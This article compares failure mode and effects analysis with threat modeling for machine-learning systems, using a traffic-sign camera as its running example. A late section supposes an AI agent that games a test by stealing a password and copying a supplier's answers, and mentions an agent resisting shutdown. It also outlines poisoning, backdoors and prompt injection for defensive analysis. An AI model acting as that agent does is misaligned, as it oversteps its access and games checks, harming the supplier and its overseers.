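# Failure Mode Analysis and Threat Modeling for Machine-Learning Systems

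## The two methods and the systems they examine

Failure mode analysis and threat modeling are structured ways of working out how a system could go wrong, preferably before anyone builds it. Failure mode analysis comes from reliability engineering. Analysts note how each part of a system could fail and trace the consequences. In threat modeling, which comes from computer security, analysts study a design to find what an attacker could do to it. Both methods apply to machine-learning (ML) systems, whose behavior comes from patterns in data rather than rules a programmer wrote.

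The same wrong output from an ML system can have an innocent or a hostile cause. For example, a car's camera may read speed-limit signs and pass the limit to the speed assistant, which sets the car's speed. If the camera reports 80 km/h when the sign shows 30, mud may have covered part of the sign, or someone may have put stickers on it to cause the misreading. The failure is intentional if an attacker caused it, as with the stickers, and unintentional if it arose from design, data or surroundings without an attacker, as with the mud.

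### How an ML system comes about and how it goes wrong

The life cycle of an ML system has four stages: data collection, training, deployment and monitoring. Engineers first collect examples, in this case photographs of road signs, and label each with the speed limit it shows. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the output matches the label on most of the photographs. Engineers then test the model on photographs they held back from training. To deploy the model, they build it into a product with a camera that supplies its input, a speed assistant that uses its output, and a channel for updates. They then monitor the outputs in use, and often add photographs from the road to the data for the next round of training.

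Trouble can enter at any stage, and often no error message announces it. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, a guide for security reviews at Microsoft, tell reviewers to find out how a team would notice outputs that are wrong but trigger no error report. Five kinds of trouble come up again and again in work on ML systems:

- Distribution shift is an accident in which the inputs that a model meets in use differ from those it learned from, so that its accuracy falls; the camera might cross a border into a country with a different typeface on its signs.
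- Data poisoning is an attack in which someone corrupts the data from which a model learns, so that it later behaves as the attacker wants.
- Evasion is an attack in which someone alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong, while the model itself stays as it was.
- Model theft is an attack in which someone sends a model many queries and uses the answers to build a copy.
- Indirect prompt injection is an attack on language models in which someone hides instructions in content that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them.

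For poisoning, Marshall and colleagues give the example of a company that trains its models on oil-futures data from a well-known website. An attacker who breaks into the website and changes the figures can poison the models without breaching the company's own systems. In 2019 they considered poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning, because there was no standard way to detect it and many teams relied on uncurated public datasets.

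Evasion needs a little mathematics. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, trained a model to outline the liver in CT scans, using a dataset from 131 patients. It did well on scans kept out of training: its Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the predicted and the true outline from 0 to 1, was 0.857. They then altered a scan by a standard recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

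x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ C(f_θ(x), y))

Here x is the original scan, y the correct outline, f_θ(x) the model's output under weights θ, and C the loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from y. Training changes the weights to reduce C. The attack leaves the weights alone and shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction increases C. A person would hardly notice the change in the scan, but the predicted outline was clearly worse. So a good score on held-back data is weak evidence that a model will withstand small changes to its input. Computing these shifts requires the model's weights, which an outsider seldom has. But an outsider can prepare the altered image on a substitute model, since an image that fools one model often fools others.

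### Failure mode and effects analysis

The U.S. military developed failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in the 1940s and documented it in 1949 in procedure MIL-P-1629, according to IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)*. Aerospace, car and semiconductor companies later adopted it. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, points out that some published histories credit Ford with creating the method in 1977, although both Ford and Toyota were using it before then.

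A team does the work, usually in a large table with one row for each way of failing. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022), an interview study with ML practitioners, describes a sequence close to the one below, which uses the camera as an example.

1. Choose the scope. The team includes the lens, the sign classifier (the model that turns an image into a limit) and the link to the speed assistant, and leaves out the brakes.
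2. List functions. The classifier's function is to report the limit on the sign ahead, in time for the car to respond.
3. List failure modes, the particular ways in which a part can fail at its function. The classifier could report nothing, report too high a limit, report too low a limit, or report the right one too late.
4. Trace effects and causes. Too high a limit leads to speeding. Mud, snow, a bent sign or a scratched lens could each cause it, and each cause gets a row of its own, because each may call for a different remedy.
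5. List controls, meaning whatever already prevents the cause or catches the failure. The car might compare the camera's limit with one stored in its map.
6. Score each row.
7. Act on the worst rows, with a named person and a deadline, and then score them again.

The scoring step uses three ratings, each normally from 1 to 10: severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D). Their product is the risk priority number:

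RPN = S × O × D

The RPN runs from 1 to 1,000. The detection rating causes confusion because a high score means that the failure is hard to detect. *Enhancing safety*, an FMEA of radiopharmaceutical treatments across several institutions, defines D as lack of detectability. Rismani and colleagues describe the scale in reverse, from least to most likely to be detected. That version cannot be right for this formula, because it would give the failures that are hardest to detect the lowest priority.

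Teams turn percentages into scores with a lookup table. Mercolli and colleagues use one from radiotherapy, of which these are some of the rows:

| Score | Occurrence: how often the failure happens | Detection: share of failures that nobody catches in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 5 | under 0.2% | 2% |
| 6 | under 0.5% | 5% |
| 7 | under 1% | 10% |
| 9 | under 5% | 20% |
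| 10 | over 5% | over 20% |

The steps between ratings are far from even. Going from 4 to 7 on the occurrence scale means ten times as many failures. The severity scale runs from no effect to catastrophe and is not defined by percentages.

Suppose road tests show that the camera reports too high a limit at 0.3% of the signs it passes because of dirt, and that the map check misses one in ten of these errors because the map is out of date or has a gap. The figures are invented, but the row would look like this:

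| Function | Failure mode | Effect | S | Cause | O | Current control | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the limit on the sign ahead | Reports 80 where the sign shows 30 | Car speeds through a residential street | 9 | Dirt on the sign; few dirty signs in the training data | 6 | Comparison with the map | 7 | 378 |

The team might collect more photographs of dirty signs and retrain the model. If errors then fell to 0.1%, occurrence would drop to 4 and the RPN to 252. A second check that left only 2% of the errors uncaught would bring detection to 5 and the RPN to 180. Severity would stay at 9, since a wrong limit would be as dangerous as before.

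A score's meaning depends on the scale. The hospital team in *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability* wrote its own table, in which a detection score of 10 means a less than 10% chance of catching the failure. A failure that goes undetected a quarter of the time would score 3 on that table and 10 on the radiotherapy scale. Some scores can be calculated from records. *Is a weekly qualitative picket fence test sufficient?*, a study of the leaves that shape the beam in radiotherapy machines, used 16,855 weekly tests. The researchers divided the number of fails by the number of tests and looked up the occurrence score for that rate, but they relied on expert judgment for the detection score. Teams that analyze a new ML product rarely have such records, so they must estimate the severity, occurrence and detection scores.

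Mercolli and colleagues worked through such an estimate for a hospital process in which a model marks lesions in scans and a physician then decides on treatment. They treated the model as one more step in the process and listed three causes of a faulty prediction:

| Cause | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Input outside the range the model was made for | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30 |
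| Model not robust to small changes in its input | 8 | 3 | 10 | 240 |

Mercolli and colleagues warn against reusing these values, which belong to a generic example. The reasoning behind them is more useful. Hardware faults are rare and easy to spot, whereas a fragile model produces errors that look like any other output, which is why it gets a score of 10. The occurrence score of 3 assumes that nobody is deliberately crafting inputs, so it would not hold if there were an attacker. They also left existing safeguards out of the first round of scoring to avoid prejudging which ones the process needs.

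They then drew a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a bad outcome and works back to its causes. Causes that are each sufficient meet at an "or" gate, and causes that must occur together meet at an "and" gate. Harm from a missed lesion required both a faulty output and a physician who failed to notice it, so a check would do the most good at that "and" gate. Reliable review by physicians would justify a lower detection score in the next round, even if the model remained just as fragile.

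The car industry has since moved away from the RPN. The joint handbook of its American and German trade bodies, AIAG and VDA, keeps the three ratings but ranks rows by an "action priority" taken from tables (VDA QMC, *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, 2023; AIAG, *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis*). Mercolli and colleagues use the RPN but wonder whether multiplying the scores is meaningful.

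System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis for accidents that arise from how parts interact, which fit badly into a table of failing parts. Suppose a car's camera correctly reads an 80 sign beside the road that applies only to the exit lane, and the car accelerates to 80 in a 30 zone. The classifier and the speed assistant have both done their jobs. In Rismani and colleagues' account of STPA, analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent. They then draw the system as a set of control loops, in which a controller sends commands to something and gets feedback from it. For each command, they look for circumstances in which giving, withholding or mistiming it would be unsafe. Finally, they write scenarios that could lead to these unsafe control actions. In the example, the unsafe control action is accelerating to 80 while the sign applies to another lane. STPA does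 not involve estimating likelihood.

### Threat modeling

Threat modeling usually means studying a representation of a system, typically a diagram, to find security and privacy problems. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* defines it similarly. ML researchers also use "threat model" more narrowly, for a statement of what one attacker wants, knows and can do. Mercolli and colleagues use the term this way when discussing altered scans, and point out that no claim about a model's robustness makes sense without such a statement.

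Two papers from 1999 shaped threat modeling. In April, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) recommended a checklist called STRIDE to all Microsoft product teams in *The threats to our products*. According to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, that paper was not publicly available for more than a decade. In December, Schneier (1999) observed in *Attack Trees* that "security" is meaningless unless one specifies from whom and for how long.

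Much current practice follows four questions that Adam Shostack, who worked on threat modeling at Microsoft, refined between 2006 and 2014. His *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024) explains the wording of each.

"What are we working on?" comes first. The usual answer is a data flow diagram, which shows processes, stores of data, outside parties and the flows between them. Shostack is relaxed about the form, and a whiteboard sketch will do. What the diagram must make visible is trust. Stellar's *How do we model threats?*, a guide for software developers, tells teams to mark the places where one system or process relies on another. A line across a flow at such a place is a trust boundary: data arriving from the far side may come from someone with other intentions. Written out as a table, the main flows around the camera are these:

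| Flow | From | To | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image of the sign | Street | Camera | Yes: anyone can reach the sign |
| Speed limit | Classifier | Speed assistant | No: both sit inside the car |
| Photographs for retraining | Cars on the road | Training data store | Yes: the manufacturer does not control what cars photograph |
| New model weights | Manufacturer's server | Classifier | Yes: the update travels over a public network |

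Marshall and colleagues include training data and the machines that store it in the threat model, and advise teams to assume that an attacker has already compromised both the data and its supplier. An analyst used to ordinary software might leave out the third row, because training happens elsewhere and long before the car is on the road.

The next question is "What can go wrong?" STRIDE gives the search some structure. The name stands for six kinds of threat. Spoofing means pretending to be someone or something else. Tampering is unauthorized change to data or code. Repudiation is denying an action when no record can prove it, information disclosure is exposing data to people who should not see it, and denial of service is making a system unavailable. Elevation of privilege means gaining powers that the system never granted. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling At Microsoft*,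 described the company's procedure as "STRIDE per element": the team takes each element of the diagram in turn and tries the categories on it. For the first flow in the table above, one resulting row might be:

| Element | Category | Threat | Who could do it | Consequence | Existing defense | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image of the sign, from street to camera | Tampering | Stickers on a 30 sign make the classifier output 80 | Anyone with access to the sign | Car speeds through a residential street | Comparison with the map | Train on altered signs; use the lower limit when camera and map differ |

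The consequence and the existing defense are the same as in the FMEA row. The category is debatable. A complete counterfeit sign would be spoofing, and Marshall and colleagues compare this family of attacks to elevation of privilege, on the grounds that the attacker now controls what the model does. The choice of category matters little to the camera team, as long as someone has considered the stickers.

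An attack tree starts from the other end, with something the attacker wants. The chapter *Attack Trees* (2014) presents it both as an alternative to STRIDE for finding threats and as a way to organize threats already on the list. The goal forms the root, and the ways of reaching it branch off below. A small tree for the camera could look like this:

- Goal: the car takes a 30 zone for an 80 zone. Any one of these is enough:
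  - Change what the camera sees
    - Put stickers on the sign, or
    - Put up a counterfeit sign
  - Change what the model learns
    - Get altered photographs into the training data, and
    - Get them past the people who check the labels
  - Change the model in the car
    - Break into the update server, and
    - Obtain the key that signs updates

An attack tree uses the same logic as a fault tree, but with an attacker's choices in place of chance events. It shows where defense takes little effort. The third branch requires two steps, one of which is obtaining the signing key, so protecting the key blocks the whole branch. An attacker could still use counterfeit signs, however well the manufacturer guards its servers.

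A team can answer the question "What are we going to do about it?" by reducing the risk, dropping a feature to remove it, accepting it, or transferring it to someone else, for instance by contract. Shostack treats repair work as separate from threat modeling. The analysis may be finished once the team has recorded the problems and is tracking them. Teams that count every later fix as part of threat modeling come to see the method as slow and expensive.

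"Did we do a good job?" began as a mechanical check that a diagram existed and that the team had found some threats. Shostack later widened it to ask whether the team filed the problems, whether it fixed them, and whether its members would do the exercise again. Over time, a company can also check whether outside testers and incident reports reveal fewer or milder problems. The camera team could start by confirming that every flow across a trust boundary has at least one entry, then test the retrained model by driving past a sign with stickers on it.

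## What the two methods assume, and where they overlap and diverge

The camera team's two tables look similar. For both, the team broke the system into parts, looked for problems in each one, wrote down the consequences and existing defenses, and decided what to deal with first. The methods differ in what analysts assume about the cause of a problem, and most of the other differences follow from that.

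*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference with two ways to check whether a message from Alice to Bob has changed. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a number calculated from the text. Bob repeats the calculation, and if his result differs, he knows that something has changed. But an eavesdropper who rewrites the message can calculate a new checksum for her version. To guard against this, Alice needs a message authentication code, which nobody can calculate without a secret key that Alice shares with Bob.

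| | Failure mode and effects analysis | Threat modeling |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Chance, wear, a design mistake or unfamiliar data | Someone who wants the failure |
| Unit of analysis | A part and its function | An asset and the paths to it |
| Combinations | Usually one failure at a time, with a fault tree for the rest | Steps that an attacker chains together |
| Likelihood | How often the failure happens | The attacker's means and motive |
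| Detection | The failure does not react to the check | The attacker may study the check and avoid it |
| Easily missed | Theft of a model that works perfectly | Mud on the sign |

The unit of analysis matters most for model theft. A thief can copy a classifier by querying it. The classifier answers every query correctly and on time, so it still performs its function, and the FMEA table has no row for the theft. The team could add "keep the model secret" to the list of functions, but someone would have to think of it. Threat modelers are more likely to do so because they look for what Lin and colleagues describe as a valuable asset, an adversary who wants it, and a vulnerability that gives the adversary access to it.

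The two methods differ in how they handle chained steps, though more by habit than in principle. Each FMEA row follows one cause, so the team might list "an altered photograph enters the training data" and "a label checker overlooks a bad photograph" as two minor rows. If each happens by accident 1% of the time, independently of the other, they coincide in only 0.01% of cases. An attacker who needs both will arrange both, so multiplying the probabilities no longer works. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), which presents a security framework for systems that use language models, reports that threat modelers also typically collect threats one by one and overlook how one enables another. The paper recommends threat paths, in which the result of each step is a precondition for the next. A fault tree with "and" gates would catch the same combinations, as long as the team doesn't assign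 probabilities as if the steps were independent.

### One misreading, scored twice

In this example with invented numbers, the camera reads a clean, undamaged 30 sign as 80 in fewer than 0.01% of cases, which scores 1 for occurrence on the radiotherapy scale that Mercolli and colleagues use. Severity scores 9. The map check misses between 10% and 20% of the errors, so detection scores 8. Then someone finds a sticker that lets them cause the same misreading whenever they want.

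| Situation | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental misreading | 9 | 1 | 8 | 72 |
| Attacker causes the misreading at will | 9 | 10 | 8 | 720 |
| Same attacker, on streets missing from the map | 9 | 10 | 10 | 900 |

With an RPN of 72, the row would sit near the bottom of the table, and the team would probably never get to it. If an attacker caused the same failure, it would be among the worst. The last row accounts for the attacker's choice of street. Accidents happen in the map's gaps only by chance, but an attacker who knows where the gaps are can put every sticker there, so the map check catches nothing.

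The jump from 72 to 720 depends on what the occurrence score measures. In the second row, it measures how often cars that pass the attacker's sign misread it, regardless of how many signs are attacked. If one sign in a million had a sticker on it, misreadings across all signs would still be rarer than 0.01%, and occurrence would go back to 1. Both scores follow the scale correctly. A team can use the 720 to rank the sticker against other attacks, but not against dirty signs, whose score of 378 is based on a frequency across all signs.

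Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) provide evidence on whether a score of 10 is realistic. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, they tested published sticker attacks, meant to hide a sign from the car, on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They did not know how the cars' systems worked, so they designed the stickers on substitute models. They tried 30 combinations of sign, attack method, substitute model and car, three times each, on the roof of a parking structure at 5 mph. In 28 combinations, the car recognized the sign every time. In the other two, both with stop signs and the same car, the attack succeeded in all three runs. No attack hid a speed-limit sign.

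The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks, but the overall rate does not describe any individual car. An occurrence score of 10 is right for one car's stop-sign function but looks far too high for the other functions, although three runs cannot rule out a modest success rate. The results also do not settle the score for the camera team, whose attacker wants the car to misread the sign rather than miss it. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving. A score of 10 is a reasonable starting assumption for an untested system, and the team should replace it after trying the attack on its own car.

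### Accidental risk and attack risk

The two occurrence scores correspond to two different probabilities. Let E be the error set, which contains every possible input that the model gets wrong. Let x be an ordinary input and d(x, E) its distance from the nearest member of E. Then:

accidental risk = P(x ∈ E)

attack risk = P(d(x, E) ≤ ε)

Accidental risk is the chance that an ordinary input falls in the error set, E. Attack risk is the chance that an ordinary input is within distance ε of E, where ε is how far the attacker can change the input. Attack risk is always at least as high as accidental risk, because an input already in E is at distance zero. Distance can be the total change in the pixels of a digital image, while the limit for a street sign is how much a person can alter it with stickers.

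A very small error set can still lie within reach of almost every input. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, worked out how close it comes, starting with a linear model, whose error set is everything on the far side of a flat boundary. They add random noise with standard deviation σ to every value in an image and call the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong μ. The distance from the original image to the nearest error is then:

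d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and at μ = 0.01 it is about −2.33. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is therefore 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy is σ√n away, where n is the number of values in the image. For the small color pictures in one of the paper's datasets, n is 3,072 and the distance is 5.54. Random changes of that size cause an error one time in a hundred, but an attacker who chooses the direction can cause one with a change less than a twentieth as large. The attacker has this advantage because the image has so many values. If it had only three, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error.

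Neural networks are not linear, but the image classifiers that Ford and colleagues tested approximately followed the formula. In one example, the noisy copies of a picture were typically at a distance of 2.22 from the original, and the model misclassified 0.21% of them as a frog. A deliberate search found an error at a distance of 0.159.

The formula also shows that a good accident record is weak evidence of resistance to attacks. If the team cut the error rate in noise from 1% to 0.01%, the occurrence score would drop to the bottom of the scale, but the distance to the nearest error would grow only from 0.23 to 0.37 for the same amount of noise.

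Mathematical proofs support the same conclusion. A theorem in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) gives conditions under which limited tampering with inputs raises the attack risk above one half. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) explains the intuition that, as inputs gain dimensions, most of the inputs the model gets right end up close to the edge of the set of inputs it gets wrong. Ford and colleagues note that such proofs typically deal with simple "toy" distributions rather than real data.

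They see accidental errors and attacks as two signs of the same weakness. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) reports that, on a controlled image problem, ordinary errors clustered near the true boundary between the classes, where people also have trouble. Errors under attack turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Photographs of dirty signs would therefore teach the camera about hard cases, but an attacker could still succeed with an easy one. However, restricting attacks to images the problem could naturally produce removed 90% of the attack errors, and training with random noise had a similar effect. Some remedies may therefore reduce both kinds of error, but the team would have to test each one against accidents and attacks separately.

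Training methods reflect the same distinction. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that keep the average loss low. Adversarial training, as Mercolli and colleagues describe it, looks for weights that keep the loss low under the worst alteration δ from a permitted set Δ:

min over θ of [ max over δ in Δ of C(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Someone has to decide which changes Δ includes, and a model trained to withstand small changes to every pixel may still fail when a sticker covers part of the sign. Adversarial training also takes more computation and can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes much of safety work as reducing average loss and security work as reducing the largest loss an adversary can inflict. Security researchers therefore often dismiss a defense after a single successful attack,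 even if the defense prevents many accidents.

Attackers can also try again. If each independent try has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The same calculation applies to a car that passes 100 signs and misreads 2% of them. Each misreading lasts only a moment, but an attacker who finds a working sticker on the hundredth try can print copies and put them up across town.

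The 87% figure holds only if the tries are independent. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, each combination worked in all three runs or in none, so putting up the same sticker again would probably gain little. The attacker's chance of success depends mainly on how many different designs they can test, and a substitute model makes testing easy.

Repeated readings can also work against an attacker. Three of the four cars remembered a sign they had detected until they drove past its position, even when Wang and colleagues took it away for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed every time the car could detect it, whereas a fake sign needs to fool the car only once. In a hypothetical case where an attack works half the time and the car takes ten independent readings, hiding succeeds about 0.1% of the time and faking 99.9%. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the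 success rates of some published attacks to account for this memory, rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less. The camera team should therefore score the car's final decision rather than a single reading by the classifier.

### One list or two

Because accidents and attacks can have the same consequences, some engineers put them in one list. A car doing 80 in a 30 zone is equally dangerous whether a prank or snowfall caused the error. *Security Informed Safety*, by Netkachova and Bloomfield, sums up the reason for combining them as "If it's not secure, it's not safe." *SAFE and Secure*, which presents a hazard analysis for systems made of many software-driven components, separates an error's immediate effect on a component from its cause. For example, a component might receive a speed limit that is too high because of either noise or tampering. Packt's *A unified versus integrated approach*,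 part of a book on automotive cybersecurity, describes a simpler version, in which the team adds malicious causes to an ordinary FMEA. Microsoft's list of ML failures, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), also covers both in one document, divided into intentional and unintentional failures.

The slogan is persuasive for the sticker, because that attack leads to a dangerous speed. It is less persuasive for model theft, which may never endanger anyone on the road. Alice's checksum also shows that two causes with the same effect may need different controls. The map check works fairly well against dirt but is useless against someone who knows where the map has gaps, so a single row with one detection score would be wrong for at least one of these cases.

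A single list may also leave out attackers in practice. Qi and colleagues note that medical device makers already had a risk management framework for safety when the U.S. Food and Drug Administration issued guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity. In one technical report on a language model, Qi and colleagues counted 299 matches for "safety" and five for "security", none of which concerned attacks on the model. Word counts are a crude measure, but the medical case suggests that a team with a full risk process can still need to be told about attackers.

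The case for two lists rests mainly on likelihood. As Qi and colleagues put it, a failure that happens by accident once in a million times may happen every time for an attacker who controls the conditions. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) argues that probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for equipment, is generally unjustified for terrorism because terrorists gather information and compare their options before they act. In a reply to critics, Brown and Cox (2011) add that an estimate of an adversary's plans can be less accurate than a random guess if the adversary uses it. For example, if the manufacturer decides that counterfeit signs are improbable and leaves the car undefended against them, they become the obvious choice for an attacker who learns of this decision.

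Not everyone accepts this. Rios and Rios Insua, in a paper on terrorism risk, cite Ezell and colleagues as defenders of traditional methods such as event trees, which assign a probability to each step of an attack. Terrorists are also an extreme case. People who put stickers on signs for fun may do so at a fairly steady rate without ever reading a risk assessment, so a frequency would describe their behavior quite well. Qi and colleagues recognize a similar gray area in language models, where casual users enter hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement. The objection to frequencies is therefore strongest for attackers who study the target, and the team should ask which kind of attacker it expects.

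Security analysts also use a substitute for frequency. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* estimates the likelihood of a threat path from exploitability scores in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a widely used rating of software weaknesses. These scores measure how easy an attack is, not how often anyone will attempt it. They also aren't clearly more objective than occurrence scores. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) cites work that finds security scores subjective, and Mercolli and colleagues call the three FMEA ratings subjective too.

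Keeping the two analyses separate would cause further problems. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal for separate Chinese terms for safety and security, lists safety features that give attackers a way in: remote diagnostic interfaces, emergency maintenance passwords and software update channels. Security measures can also cause accidents. The camera team responded to stickers by using the lower limit whenever the camera and map differ. On a highway, a counterfeit 30 sign, or a sign misread without any attacker, would then make the car slow down sharply in fast traffic. The team could easily miss this if it didn't check the new rule in its FMEA.

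Packt's book calls the choice between one merged analysis and two connected ones "not so obvious." The evidence favors two connected analyses. They can use the same diagram, consequences and severity scores, since none of these depends on the cause. Likelihood and detection need separate entries for accidents and attacks, and every fix needs to be reviewed for both. Lin and colleagues similarly want distinct definitions and methods, but one approach to managing the risks throughout the system's life.

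### Harm without a failure or an attacker

Both lists can be complete by their own standards and still omit serious harm. The exit-lane sign led to a car driving at 80 where the limit was 30, although no part had failed and nobody had attacked the system.

Khlaaf considers this the central weakness of borrowing either method for AI. In her account, FMEA comes from hardware, where parts fail at random and engineers can measure how often. Software fails systematically, meaning that a design flaw produces the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. ML adds another difficulty because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Threat modeling protects a system from its surroundings, so Khlaaf considers it poorly suited to safety work, which is concerned with the harm that a system causes to its surroundings by itself.

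She illustrates the gap with an automated car that might be required to get into the correct lane before a turn. The car could meet that requirement and still cut off other drivers, so it needs a separate safety requirement not to cross a lane boundary if this would force others to brake, accelerate or swerve beyond a set limit. She also gives the example of a language model whose output puts some groups of people at a disadvantage. This hazard does not depend on any part breaking, and she rates its severity as critical and its likelihood as occasional, between 0.1% and 10%.

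Khlaaf's solution is a wider assessment that starts from hazards and includes threats as one type of hazard. Before listing hazards, the team describes the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. These include its application, its users, how people and data reach it, and the groups it might harm. For the camera, the description would have to say whether the car can be on roads where each lane has its own speed limit. Writing that down would probably lead the team to the problem with the exit lane.

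Khlaaf's account of FMEA fits hardware better than it fits some newer uses. Mercolli and colleagues treat a fragile model as a cause of failure and list adversarial attacks among the sources of faulty input, and neither is random wear. But her main point still holds, because a table of functions that fail has no obvious row for a function that works and does harm. The wider assessment is no better at ranking. Khlaaf multiplies severity by probability, but she leaves estimating the probabilities outside the scope of her paper and calls it an open problem.

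Leveson (2020), in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, reaches a similar position from systems theory. She defines safety and security together and insists that neither is the same as reliability, since a system can do exactly what its designers specified and still cause a loss. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, shift the focus of security analysis from the threat to the structure that let the system become vulnerable. For the camera, that structure includes a speed assistant that acts on a limit without knowing which lane it applies to. Correcting this would help both with the exit-lane sign and with an attacker who puts a genuine sign where it does not belong. STPA, which follows this approach, avoids the dispute over frequencies but gives the team no ranking, so a manufacturer with a limited budget would still need another way to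 decide what to fix first.

### Agents that breach security on their own

An AI agent, which plans and takes actions through tools, can make it hard to tell an accident from an attack. Suppose the manufacturer tells an agent to raise the sign classifier's test score. The agent searches the company's network, finds a file with the password to a supplier's server, logs in and copies the test answers. This is a break-in, although no outsider took part and no employee wanted one.

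This is a safety failure under the definitions that Lin and colleagues propose, because security involves an intentional adversary, such as a hacker, a criminal organization, a state or a malicious insider, and there was none here. Qi and colleagues likewise discuss the control of autonomous systems under safety, with the example of an agent that learns to prevent its operators from shutting it down. The supplier's security staff, however, would treat the incident like any other intrusion, because something searched for a way into the supplier's server, found one and took confidential data.

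Whether the event is a matter of safety or security depends on whose system the analysts have drawn. Khlaaf describes safety as concerned with a system harming its surroundings, and security as concerned with the surroundings harming a system. The event is therefore a safety problem from the manufacturer's side and a security problem from the supplier's. Both labels are correct, so asking who harmed whom does not help to choose between them.

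Each team has to adjust its own method. An FMEA team could add the failure mode "agent acts outside its task", but an occurrence score from test runs may be badly off. An agent that can try many routes needs only one to work, so the relevant probability, as with attack risk, is the chance that a usable route exists within reach. The detection score has a related problem. If the agent tries another route whenever a check blocks one, the routes that succeed will tend to be those that no check covers, even if the agent isn't hiding anything.

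Threat modelers would have to add a trust boundary to their diagram between the agent and the company's network, which they might otherwise leave out because the agent belongs to the company. STRIDE then applies in the usual way. Logging in with someone else's password is spoofing, and copying the answers is information disclosure. The team can enter the agent under "who could do it" without deciding whether an agent can have intentions. In place of a motive, the team can write down what would bring the agent closer to completing its task.

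## Lists that put attacks and accidents side by side

After finishing a diagram, a team still has to think of what could go wrong, and a published list of known problems can supply ideas. Microsoft released three connected documents for this purpose in November 2019. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) describes them as a list of failures for engineers and policymakers, a threat modeling guide for developers, and a "bug bar" for security incident responders. The bug bar is a table in which responders look up a reported problem to decide how serious it is.

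Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote the list, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, after more than 200 papers on attacks against ML had come out in two years, too many for practitioners to follow. They recommend that engineers first browse the list to see what kinds of failure exist, then use the guide to find which ones threaten their system and plan countermeasures, and finally look up the severity in the bug bar. The list doesn't include remedies, because the right defense depends on the system and the attacker.

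The camera team might start with "poisoning" on the list. In the guide, Marshall and colleagues split this into targeted poisoning, which makes the model get chosen examples wrong, and indiscriminate poisoning, which ruins the data as a whole. For both, they suggest measuring daily how the training data varies and rejecting samples that make the model worse. They compare each threat to one familiar to security engineers. For example, indiscriminate poisoning resembles a denial-of-service attack by someone with a valid login. If someone later reports altered photographs in the training data, an incident responder can look up "data poisoning" in the bug bar.

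### Eleven attacks and six accidents

The first half of the list covers intentional failures:

| Attack | Example | Compromises | Breaks a traditional access rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation (evasion) | Noise added to an X-ray changes the result from normal to abnormal | Integrity | No |
| Poisoning | With 8% malicious records in the data, the dose of a blood thinner changes by 75% for half the patients | Integrity | No |
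| Model inversion | Researchers reconstruct a face from a name and access to the model | Confidentiality | No |
| Membership inference | Researchers predict a patient's main procedure from age, gender and hospital | Confidentiality | No |
| Model stealing | Researchers copy a credit-risk model with 1,150 queries in ten minutes | Confidentiality | No |
| Reprogramming | Researchers make an image classifier count squares | Integrity, availability | No |
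| Physical adversarial example | Patterned sunglasses defeat face recognition | Integrity | No |
| Malicious provider | The provider recovers faces and text from a customer's training data | Confidentiality | Yes |
| Supply-chain attack | Someone adds malicious code to a popular ready-made model | Integrity | Yes |
| Backdoor | A classifier reads stop signs as speed limits, but only if they carry a certain sticker | Confidentiality, integrity | Yes |
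| Flaw in supporting software | A corrupt image exploits a bug and causes a misclassification | All three | Yes |

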